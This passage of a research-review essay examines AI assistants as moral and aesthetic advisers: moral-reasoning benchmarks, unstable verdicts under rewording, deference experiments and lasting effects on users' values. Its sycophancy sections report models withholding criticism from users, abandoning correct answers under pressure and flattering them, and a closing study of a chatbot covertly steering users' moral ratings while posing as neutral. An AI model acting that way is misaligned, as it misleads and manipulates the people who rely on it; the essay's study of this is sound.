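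GPT-4o may have seen some of those columns in training. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4, the model they tested, was released. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that its answers would read like his. Readers who rated single pieces of advice found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. Readers who saw both without knowing who had written them preferred GPT-4's in 57% of choices. Eleven academics and clergy with expertise in ethics preferred GPT-4's in 55.5% of choices, but the group was too small to establish a real preference.

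The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that such ratings show good judgment. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he says that people who read quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about at length. In the same article, Terwiesch acknowledges that it is hard to separate the appeal of a model's advice from its persuasiveness. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to a similar study of GPT-4 and undergraduates, attributes the high ratings to style. The expert panel partly addresses Marcus's objection, since its members had no obvious reason to be impressed by fluent but shallow advice. The ratings give Leila some reason to think an assistant's advice will be about as useful as a good columnist's, but they don't show how often either is right.

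### Whether models notice what matters

Kilov and colleagues tested AI models on the steps involved in reaching a moral verdict. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 12 short moral scenarios from earlier research. The models had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Then 590 people compared the models' answers with each other and with answers by members of the public. No model did significantly worse than the public at any step, and GPT-4o did better at four of the five. The researchers had chosen the best of several human answers to each scenario, so the models were compared with stronger answers than a typical member of the public would give.

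Scenarios of this kind leave out most irrelevant details, so their writers have already done part of the work of picking out what matters. For a second experiment, the researchers wrote new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with many irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant ones. A real user's message falls somewhere in between. Leila chooses which facts about her father to include, so the assistant may have less to sort through, but she may also leave out the most important fact.

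*MoReBench* (2025) is a larger test of moral reasoning, with 1,000 dilemmas. For each dilemma, experts in moral philosophy listed criteria for a good analysis, and an automated judge checks whether a model's answer meets each one. Strong models met only about 60–75% of the criteria, which seemed to show that they reason rather poorly about morality.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that much of this shortfall comes from the test. They point out that the philosophers had listed everything a good answer might consider, whereas the models had written ordinary answers, which naturally leave things out. So they asked models to write lists of criteria too, and checked how many of the philosophers' points these included. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the results were:

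| Model | Philosophers' points in its list | Score for its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Models also listed many points that the philosophers had missed. Zhu and Lazar examined 100 dilemmas on which the philosophers seemed to have the most to add. Across 11 models, they counted 5,748 points that only the model had listed and 2,542 that only the philosophers had. Many of the models' extra points were practical, such as suggesting workable steps or separating facts from assumptions.

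Zhu and Lazar then looked at how the philosophers had worded their criteria. Under MoReBench's instructions, each criterion should describe something most good answers would include, but many bundled several demands together or required a particular line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that broke this rule and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the changes. This altered 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

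The lists are good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a dilemma. They are weaker evidence of judgment, because two small models did almost as well as the best ones, and Mistral 7B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone who lists enough considerations will include most of the philosophers' points, even without knowing which should decide the case. The higher scores are also less convincing because two of the scored models helped decide which criteria were too demanding. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that nobody gave people the same analysis task, so even the original scores might be as good as a person's. They add that this kind of marking can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the analysis.

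On this evidence, the laptop seller can more safely ask an assistant what she has overlooked than ask it which consideration should win.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

The psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared the moral advice of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with the judgments of 285 Americans. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes their experiments. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people. They also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, a bias that people did not show. Such a model might answer "no" both when the laptop seller asks whether she should keep her promise and when she asks whether she should break it.

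Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The researchers traced the biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The biases appeared in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in a version without this training.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum without changing the conflict in any of them. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, which could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to decide. Small edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This means little, because the models disagreed with themselves on 4–13% of dilemmas even when the wording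 stayed the same. But changing the point of view, for example by telling the story in the third person, changed 24.3% of verdicts.

The models changed 24.3% of their verdicts when the dilemmas were retold, which limits how accurate they could have been. If each dilemma has one correct verdict and the retelling preserves it, a model that changes its verdict is wrong at least once. Average accuracy across the two versions is then at most about 88%, and could be far lower because unchanged verdicts can also be wrong.

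The format of the task affected the models' verdicts more than the story did. The researchers varied whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict, and whether the instructions came with the dilemma or separately. Verdicts agreed across these formats only 67.6% of the time. Having models deliberate explicitly made verdicts only a little more stable.

Verdicts changed most often in morally ambiguous cases, and a model that gave varying answers to the original wording was more likely to change its verdict after a rewrite. A user can therefore ask an assistant the same question in several separate chats. If the answers vary, she shouldn't rely much on any one of them.

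Consistency alone doesn't show that an assistant's moral judgments are reliable. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports results for 1,000 identical requests about the trolley problem, which asks whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the remaining cases. OpenAI's o1-mini was far more consistent, saying yes 99.2% of the time, but someone who thinks it wrong to pull the lever would consider nearly all of its answers wrong.

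Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences don't hold up.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini and Grok. The models repeatedly judged which of two wrongs was worse, such as physically hurting someone or betraying a group. If these choices come from a ranking, a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C will also judge A worse than C. In 36 of 60 sets of choices, the models' answers fitted a single ranking, though often only weakly. But reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or how the answers departed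 from one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, this moved physical harm from the worst wrong on Grok's list to the second least bad. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with no change in three of its six comparisons.

When the researchers averaged each model's answers across all the sets, four of the five models seemed to have a sensible ranking much like most people's. A study that reports only averages could therefore make a model look steadier than it would to someone who asks it one question. But the researchers tested the models without letting them reason first, so the results may not apply to an assistant that reasons before it answers. People's moral choices can also depend on the order of the options.

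### Giving way to the user

Sycophancy can lead a model to misjudge a user's conduct even when it would judge the same conduct correctly in someone else. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested this with 200 posts from Am I the Asshole. They asked seven models to evaluate the narrator of each post, then sent the same post as if the user had written it. In one post, the narrator was a juror who recognised the defendant as someone he had disliked at college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. One model called this highly unethical when evaluating the narrator, but when it answered him as the user, it said that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

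All seven models withheld many of their critical verdicts when they addressed the user, and they rarely became more critical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 28%, GPT-5 41% and Llama 3.3 46%. Most of the models withheld more when they had information about the user's emotional state, particularly that the user was lonely or distressed. Often the model stopped judging rather than saying that the user was right.

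The harsher verdicts that models give when they judge narrators as third parties aren't necessarily correct. Claude found 94% of these narrators in the wrong and the Qwen model only 58%, so at least one model was often mistaken. But a user who wants a model's less partial view can describe her situation as if it had happened to someone else.

Researchers can also tell a model the same story from each side. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts a model as sycophantic if it clears both narrators of blame. In an earlier study by Myra Cheng and her colleagues, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite, models affirmed both sides in nearly half of cases. In some quarrels nobody is at fault, but a model that clears whoever asks can't help people find out whether that is true of theirs.

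Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how nine models respond to pushback by telling them that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without saying why. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when pushed towards the right one, and abandoned 32% of their right answers when pushed away from them. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

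The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the models matched the test's moral answer key only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, no better than chance. Models whose answers had so little to do with the key would be expected to yield equally whether they were pushed toward it or away from it. The study does show that some models yield far too easily to pressure that comes with no reasons. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68% of its correct moral answers, and GPT-4o abandoned 13%. The nine models tested were GPT-4o and others that are older or smaller than today's leading models.

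*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model rated 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then read an argument for a different rating. The models moved 30–50% of the way towards that rating when it was one or two points from their own, but only 7–24% when it was at least four points away. So they did not simply agree with whatever they read. Some of this movement may have been reasonable, since they had read an argument. But a user who nudges an assistant a little at a time may move it further than one who contradicts it outright.

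Long conversations seem to make the problem worse. In tests of advice about romantic relationships, *Sweet Talkers* (2026) found that models became more likely to affirm the user's ethical position as the conversation went on. The increase was much smaller for Gemini 3 Flash than for GPT-5 Mini.

The best evidence on late-2026 models comes from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Another model played a user who sent five messages about an everyday matter and pressed for a particular answer. The share of conversations in which the assistant was sycophantic ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. Nearly all the sycophancy identified came after the first reply, and it was most common in conversations about family and friends.

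These rates are probably higher than users normally encounter, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when a test model failed only one, kept that one. About two thirds of the failures were mild. A good adviser should change its position when the user gives new evidence that justifies doing so, and none of the assistants ever refused to.

Sycophancy is also fairly easy to reduce. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27% to 3%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. But the assistants then more often ignored or misdescribed what users had said about their feelings. An instruction that also asked for warmth avoided this and still cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate to 8%, though the researchers had tuned that instruction to do well on their own test.

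These results concern sycophancy in general, not just moral verdicts. The rewording studies above didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so they don't show whether these models' moral verdicts are steadier than those of earlier models.

### What an echo costs

Sycophancy does most damage when it makes a user more confident. Suppose again that the laptop seller is right 70% of the time and her adviser 85%, with independent errors. When they agree, they are right 93% of the time. Now suppose that on half of her questions, chosen at random, the adviser just repeats her opinion. Over 2,000 questions, the expected results are:

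| | Agree and right | Agree and wrong | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser judges for itself (1,000 questions) | 595 | 45 | 360 |
| Adviser echoes her (1,000 questions) | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| All 2,000 questions | 1,295 | 345 | 360 |

They now agree on 1,640 questions and are right on 1,295 of them, or 79%. Their agreement should therefore raise her confidence from 70% to 79%. If she doesn't know about the echoing, she will raise it to 93%.

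When the adviser disagrees with her, it is still right 71% of the time, because it disagrees only when it judges independently. But it disagrees half as often, so it catches about 43% of her mistakes, whereas an independent adviser would catch 85%.

Sycophancy led the models that Li and colleagues tested to withhold criticism, but seldom to withhold approval. Suppose the seller believes that she treated her uncle fairly, and her adviser is right 85% of the time when judging strangers. If it turns 28% of its critical verdicts into approval, the lowest rate in the study, its approval should make her 84% confident that she was fair. At the highest rate, 46%, she should be 80% confident. Criticism from such an adviser therefore deserves more attention than its approval.

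### Poems, pictures and praise

None of these studies compared a model's judgments of poems, pictures or music with those of expert judges, so they don't show whether an assistant is a good judge of Evelyn's poem. Language models can predict people's evaluations better than chance, but that isn't enough to rely on if she is about to quit her job to write.

To test an assistant for her purposes, researchers would have to use unpublished poems, because a model's training data may include opinions of famous ones. They would ask several editors and the model to choose the better poem from each of many pairs, without naming the poets. They would also measure how often the editors agreed with one another. If two editors usually agreed on 70% of pairs, a model that agreed with each of them on 70% would match their judgments about as well as another editor. Even then, Wallbank's doubt about whether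 anyone can tell which critics are reliable would apply to the editors.

An assistant might rank other people's poems well and still flatter Evelyn about hers. Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether eight models kept praise and blame in proportion to the evidence. On average, the models failed to do so in 16% of conversations. That figure includes unfair blame as well as excessive praise, and the conversations covered everyday subjects rather than literature, so it only suggests what might happen with a poem.

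Praise from an assistant that praises nearly everything is weak evidence of quality, even when the praise is detailed. Suppose Evelyn thinks there is a 50% chance that her poem is good enough to publish, and the assistant praises 95% of good poems and 80% of weak ones. If it praises hers, she should raise her estimate only to 54%, and if it doesn't, she should lower it to 20%.

She could learn more by asking for a comparison. If she mixes her poem with several by other people, removes the names and asks which is weakest, the assistant can't please her by praising them all. She should then repeat the question in a new chat with the poems in a different order, in case their order affects the answer, as it did in the moral rankings Wasson and colleagues tested.

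## Whether people weigh an AI's reasons or take its verdict

A flawed assistant does less harm to people who weigh its reasons than to people who accept its verdicts. Pessimists about moral deference also think that only people who weigh the reasons stand to gain moral understanding. Chat records show whether people ask for reasons or verdicts, and experiments can show, less directly, which they use.

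### What people ask for

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, sorted users' messages by whether they asked a model to settle a personal question or to help the user settle it. They searched about 68,000 messages from two public collections, one of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and a smaller one from 2026. Most messages concerned other things, such as code or facts. The personal ones fell into four pairs:

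| What the user is doing | Asking for an answer | Asking for help in thinking | Share asking for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | Does this text mean she is upset? | How else could I read this text? | Over 90% |
| Judging what is right or fair | Was my manager unfair to me? | What bears on whether he was fair? | Over 90% |
| Choosing what to do | Plan my evening | What are some options for my evening? | 44–45% |
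| Writing to someone | Write her an apology | Make my apology shorter | 52–56% |

A language model did the sorting, and it agreed with human checkers on more than 70% of a sample.

The second row matters most here. Its 90% shows how often users ask for a verdict, which is probably much more often than they defer to one. Cheng and colleagues point out that they measured how people ask, not what they do with the reply. Few people would ask even a close friend for a list of relevant considerations. Rosa asked whether she had done anything wrong by taking credit for Ben's layout. Her question counts as asking for an answer both in the version where she argued with the assistant until she understood and in the version where she skimmed its reasons.

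The researchers also persuaded 52 Americans to share an analysis of their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of messages that asked for an answer rose steadily over this period. Participants increasingly asked the model to make decisions and interpret situations, and asked less often for a range of options. The models also changed a great deal in those years, so the rise may partly reflect their new abilities.

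Participants misjudged how they used AI. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked the ways they used it, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named the most common one. As a group, they ranked asking for a decision fourth, though it was first, and asking for different perspectives on a value judgment second, though it was second to last. After seeing the results, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less. One explained that under stress, "I tend to just ask AI to make decisions for me".

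These people aren't typical users. Of the 932 who started the survey, 139 qualified because they regularly discussed personal matters with ChatGPT or Claude and had held more than 50 conversations, and 52 of those finished. The older public collection also overrepresents heavy users. In the newer collection, men, people under 34 and people who used AI at least weekly asked for answers more often than others. The researchers compared how people phrased their messages, not how many people sought advice, so this doesn't show that young men seek more moral advice.

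Landes and colleagues think people are fairly unlikely to ask a language model for moral advice at all. This is compatible with the chat records, in which personal questions are a minority. But Cheng and colleagues say more than a billion people use conversational AI each month, so even an uncommon kind of request would produce a great deal of advice.

### Why people ask for answers

To find out what leads people to ask for answers, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision they were facing. Some knew they were talking to an AI model, while others believed the model was another participant. People asked for an answer in 20% of their messages to the AI and 11% of their messages to the supposed human. They may expect an AI to know what they should do, or feel it is ruder to demand a verdict from a stranger. But a model also writes differently when it poses as a human, which could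 account for some of the gap.

People who described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to ask it for answers. Feeling warmly toward AI might lead people to rely on it, or they might feel warmly toward it because they already rely on it.

The assistant's behaviour also seems to affect how often people ask it for answers. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked to an AI that affirmed them, one that challenged them or a balanced one that did neither. People asked for answers in 5.4% of messages to the affirming AI, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The differences are small, but they suggest that people ask for verdicts more often when an assistant takes sides, even against them.

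### Distrust that makes little difference

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies in which 2,604 participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. They were especially wary of utilitarian advice, which favours the best overall outcome even if it means harming someone, and they expected AI to give more of it than humans would. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human.

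This distrust has little effect on how people use advice they have read. Landes and colleagues gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas in the first of three experiments, including the one about the laptop and the uncle. Some participants read only GPT-4o's advice to take the selfish option, and others only its advice to take the generous one. The researchers told some that ChatGPT had written the advice and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who held a PhD in philosophy. Participants then marked on a 100-point scale what should be done.

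Participants who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end of the scale than those who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the researchers found no sign that his advice influenced their answers more.

The two advisers may still have differed in persuasiveness. The estimated difference between them was only about 2 points, but the margin of error, based on the published figures, is about 11 points in either direction, which is nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself.

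An earlier experiment suggests that a human label may help a little. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for and sometimes against, depending on the wording. They then showed its answers to Americans considering the trolley problem. In one version, the only way to save five people from a trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path.

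*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports that, in that version, 63% of the people whom ChatGPT advised to push the stranger thought it right to do so, compared with 25% of those it advised not to. When the same answers came from an unnamed "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%. The advice made a difference of 38 points under ChatGPT's name and 55 points under the other label. The contrast between the labels just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that they mattered. Under both labels, the majority's judgment on whether to kill the stranger changed with the advice.

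Participants didn't notice how much the advice had affected them. When the researchers asked what they would have thought without it, 80% said they would have made the same judgment. Yet participants' answers to this question still depended on which advice they had read.

Other studies have had mostly similar results. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people much as an expert's did, though not in every decision. People who were more afraid of being wrong followed both advisers more, whether or not they trusted AI. Across the four studies in a 2026 dissertation, Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human advice. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more but still tended to move their judgments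 towards the AI's advice.

*Me vs. the machine?* reports, by contrast, that people who knew ChatGPT had written some advice rated it as worse, and recommended relying on it less, than people who thought another online worker had written the same words. The difference in task may explain this, because a person can rate advice poorly and still move towards the view it supports. These participants assessed the advice, whereas Landes and colleagues and Krügel and colleagues looked at what people thought about the dilemma after reading advice.

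### Whether seeing the advice changes attitudes

The experiment with advice from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist had a second part, which tested whether people object less to AI once they see what it writes. Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups and gave each person five of the column's dilemmas:

| What the group saw | Choices that favoured the human |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
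| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school, reports that initially resistant participants became more accepting as they saw how good the AI's reasoning was. The experiment can't show this, because the researchers compared separate groups and tested each person only once. They also asked the first group which source it would prefer to get advice from, but asked the others which piece of advice was more useful. Someone could find ChatGPT's reply more useful and still prefer to take a marital problem to a person. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change in wording may explain some of the drop from 73% to 53%.

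The other two groups answered the same question about the same texts. Naming the sources lowered the AI's percentage by about 7 points, so some reluctance remained even among people who could read the advice for themselves.

On four of the 20 dilemmas, people favoured the AI less after seeing its advice. When the researchers reread these, they noticed that Appiah had said clearly what to do and the AI had been more abstract. Four dilemmas are too few to establish much, but the pattern would fit the chat records if people want an adviser to give them an answer.

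### An adviser with a bad record

If people ignore who is advising them because they are weighing the reasons, they are doing what pessimists recommend. An argument is just as good when it comes from a machine, even one that has just talked nonsense. In their second experiment, with 490 people, Landes and colleagues tested whether talking nonsense makes an adviser less persuasive.

Participants first judged one of two dilemmas, about the laptop or a used car. Then they put their own questions to "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either useful or useless. The useless version told one person who asked about lazy teammates that the group should try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useless advice at −33 and the useful advice at 38. Finally, everyone returned to the original dilemma and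 read one of the sensible passages from the first experiment, which they believed AdviceAI had just written.

The selfish and generous passages moved people's answers about 24 points apart among those who had met the useful AdviceAI, and about 29 points apart among those who had met the useless one. That difference could easily be due to chance. But the data are consistent with a good record adding at most about 5 points, so this null result is much more informative than the one about the philosopher.

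At the end, people given the useless version still said they were less willing to follow its advice, although they had just followed it as much as the others had followed the useful version's.

### Verdicts with and without reasons

The third experiment varied the reasons AdviceAI gave. All 663 participants encountered the useful AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option in the dilemma they had already judged. One group read the usual reasons for it. Another read a blunt recommendation with no reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the situation to keep the length similar. A third read absurd reasons, such as that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated if it sold for only $200.

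| Reasons given | Average change in people's answers |
|---|---|
| Good | About 10 points more selfish |
| None | 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd | 7 points more generous |

Landes and colleagues don't report the first figure separately, but it can be calculated from the combined average for the first two groups if they were about the same size. They found no significant difference between those groups and conclude that good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons. But people who read the good reasons said the reasons had made them rethink their answer more.

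The evidence for this conclusion is rather weak. Good reasons seem to have added about 3 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so they may have added nothing or doubled the effect of the bare verdict.

Krügel and colleagues provide better evidence in their 2025 paper. They returned to the stranger on the bridge with 1,269 people, and cut ChatGPT's argument from half of the answers so that only its verdict remained. These are the percentages who thought it right to push him:

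| Adviser | Advice | Told to push | Told not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Moral advisor" | With an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| "Moral advisor" | Verdict only | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT | With an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | Verdict only | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The advice made slightly less difference when it came with an argument. Allowing for sampling error, the arguments could have added at most about 3 points on average to a difference of more than 50 points. The arguments dated from December 2022, and the researchers had described them in their first paper as well phrased but not very deep, so better arguments might have had more effect.

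Krügel and colleagues suggest that people accept advice, with or without reasons, because it offers an easy way out of a painful choice. *Justification optional*, the version published in 2026, presents this only as a possibility. The idea is hard to reconcile with the experiment, since participants in a five-minute survey had no real dilemma to escape. They may have followed the advice because nothing depended on their answer. Leila, who has to live with her decision about her father, might examine the reasons more carefully, or she might be even more eager for someone to decide for her, like the man or woman who turned to AI under stress.

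The researchers also think that people follow the advice first and find it plausible afterwards. Participants who followed the advice rated the same wording as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT than when it came from a moral adviser, even though they thought ChatGPT had less moral authority. Another explanation is that these participants expected less of a chatbot and were pleasantly surprised.

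### Advice that seems good enough

Landes and colleagues conclude that people check each piece of advice for obvious faults and, if they find none, defer to it because it "seems good enough". People often treat AI-written code this way, checking only that it looks likely to work. This would explain why the potted plants did no lasting damage, why a bare verdict worked about as well as a reasoned one, and why the sentient laptop persuaded nobody.

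The experiments fit this reading, but they also fit others. In the version without reasons, participants still got advice to sell the laptop "for more money" and a reminder that an online buyer might pay $300. The money is the main reason for the selfish option, and the good reasons mostly elaborated on it, so participants in either group could have weighed the same consideration themselves. A better test would use a reason that people are unlikely to think of themselves and see whether it persuades them more than the verdict does.

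Averages may also hide people who do weigh reasons. The good version included a reassurance that the uncle would likely understand. One reader might find this convincing, while another thinks of her own uncle and becomes less willing to sell. If these reactions roughly cancel out, the reasons will seem to have had no effect, even though both readers weighed them.

It can also be sensible to accept a verdict without hearing the reasons. Everyone in the third experiment had just received several useful answers from AdviceAI, with reasons, and could fairly assume that it had reasons this time too. If they accepted its verdict on that basis, they were still deferring, but because of its record, which is what Howell and Lange would want from someone who defers at all. The second experiment doesn't rule this out, because the adviser with the bad record gave good reasons at the end. Perhaps people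 accept a verdict without reasons only from an adviser with a good record, and otherwise look at the arguments. To test this, researchers would need to have the adviser with the bad record give a verdict without reasons and see whether people accept it.

The "good enough" reading doesn't easily explain how people responded to the absurd reasons. They moved 7 points away from the advice, whereas someone who defers unless she sees a warning sign should ignore the advice when she sees one and keep her original answer. They may have been weighing reasons crudely, concluding that if this was the best case for selling online, the case must be weak. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted the reversal and advise caution about it. They also had no group that answered twice without any advice, so some of the movement may have come from thinking about the promise a second time.

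On balance, the experiments make it likely that many people give a plausible verdict considerable weight whether or not it comes with reasons. They don't show that people ignore reasons, and they provide little evidence about longer exchanges, because participants read a few sentences and couldn't reply. Rosa, by contrast, understood what she had done to Ben only after raising two objections. GPT-4o and the 2022 version of ChatGPT are also old models, and newer ones may give reasons that are harder to ignore.

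These experiments also didn't test judgments about whether a film or a poem was good. In their review of earlier research, Krügel and colleagues report that people prefer advice about songs, films and restaurants from friends rather than strangers, and that they follow advice based on intuition more readily in matters of taste. So Evelyn might care even less about an assistant's reasons for recommending a film than the laptop seller does about its arguments for keeping a promise, but that research is older than ChatGPT.

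If people accept whatever seems good enough, they will reject claims about sentient laptops but miss most of the mistakes that assistants are likely to make. A model that overlooks an important fact or gives in to the user usually still sounds sensible. People may also reject good advice. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found that people judged health advice more by whether it seemed intuitive than by whether it came from a nurse or an AI. If they treat moral advice the same way, Peter, who is bad at spotting sexism, will trust an assistant's verdict when it misses the same sexism he does and doubt it when it points that sexism out.

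Researchers could test for deference more directly by telling participants who changed their minds that the adviser had malfunctioned, then counting how many go back to their first answer. Neither Landes and colleagues nor Krügel and colleagues tried this.

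## What repeated reliance does to people and to shared values

Most participants in those experiments read a few sentences of advice and never dealt with the adviser again. Leila may consult the same assistant every week for years, and so may millions of other people. This could change what they value, weaken their ability to judge for themselves, strain their relationships, and make values and tastes more alike across the population. Experiments have tested the effects on values and relationships. The claim that reliance weakens people's ability to make moral judgments rests mostly on argument, and the claim that it makes values and tastes more alike rests on argument and some evidence from creative writing.

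### Changed values

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from outcomes. First, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without AI.

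In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, and in the other half a similar act does not. Someone who rejects the act in both kinds of case has a strong rule-based inclination. Someone who accepts it only when it does more good has a strong outcome-based one. These were the average scores, with higher numbers for stronger inclinations:

| Inclination | Version discussed with | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
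|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Outcome-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Rule-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Outcome-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based inclination and 0.98 in outcome-based inclination. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. With a difference of 0.90, the average member of one group scores higher than roughly 82% of the other group. With a difference of 0.53, that falls to roughly 70%.

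People were randomly assigned to the versions, so the contrast between the groups is good evidence that the versions influenced them. But the experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how far either group moved from where it would otherwise have been. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included people who judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with them, people who used the rule-based version scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rule-based inclination, and people who used the outcome-based version scored 0.67 higher on outcome-based inclination. Neither experiment included a chatbot that discussed the dilemmas without favouring a principle, so part of these differences could come from simply discussing the dilemmas.

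Lyu and colleagues think the effect lasted because participants had internalised the arguments. But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their earlier conclusions. Testing them on new dilemmas would have shown whether their values had changed.

To look for effects beyond the dilemmas, the researchers also asked participants in the second experiment to rate 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination, legal euthanasia and the torture of terrorists. They estimated that the rule-based version, by strengthening people's rule-based inclination, made them less willing to vote for each policy, by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. They found no such effect for the outcome-based version. They suggest that people who think in terms of rules are wary of endorsing any change that might violate a value.

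These figures are indirect effects, which combine the chatbot's effect on people's inclinations with the link between those inclinations and their policy views. An indirect effect can appear even when the groups hardly differ in overall support for a policy, and something else may explain why inclinations and policy views go together. The figures are therefore weak evidence that talking to a chatbot about dilemmas would change anyone's vote.

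It is also unclear whether the participants deferred. They had about two and a half exchanges with the AI on each dilemma, so they heard arguments and could object, as Rosa did. But Krügel and colleagues found that a bare verdict moved people about as much as a verdict with an argument, and Lyu and colleagues did not test an AI that gave only verdicts, so they could not check whether the same was true in their study.

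Even if the participants did judge by the reasons, their views still depended on which version they happened to get, because each version gave them the case for one principle. Weighing the reasons protects Leila from a bad argument, but not from an adviser who leaves out good arguments on the other side.

An adviser can also hide that it is doing this. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position", but also to push each person's rating of an immoral act away from their first answer without stating the direction. Someone could think carefully about everything the coach said and never learn why it had raised those points.

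### Moral verdicts in ordinary use

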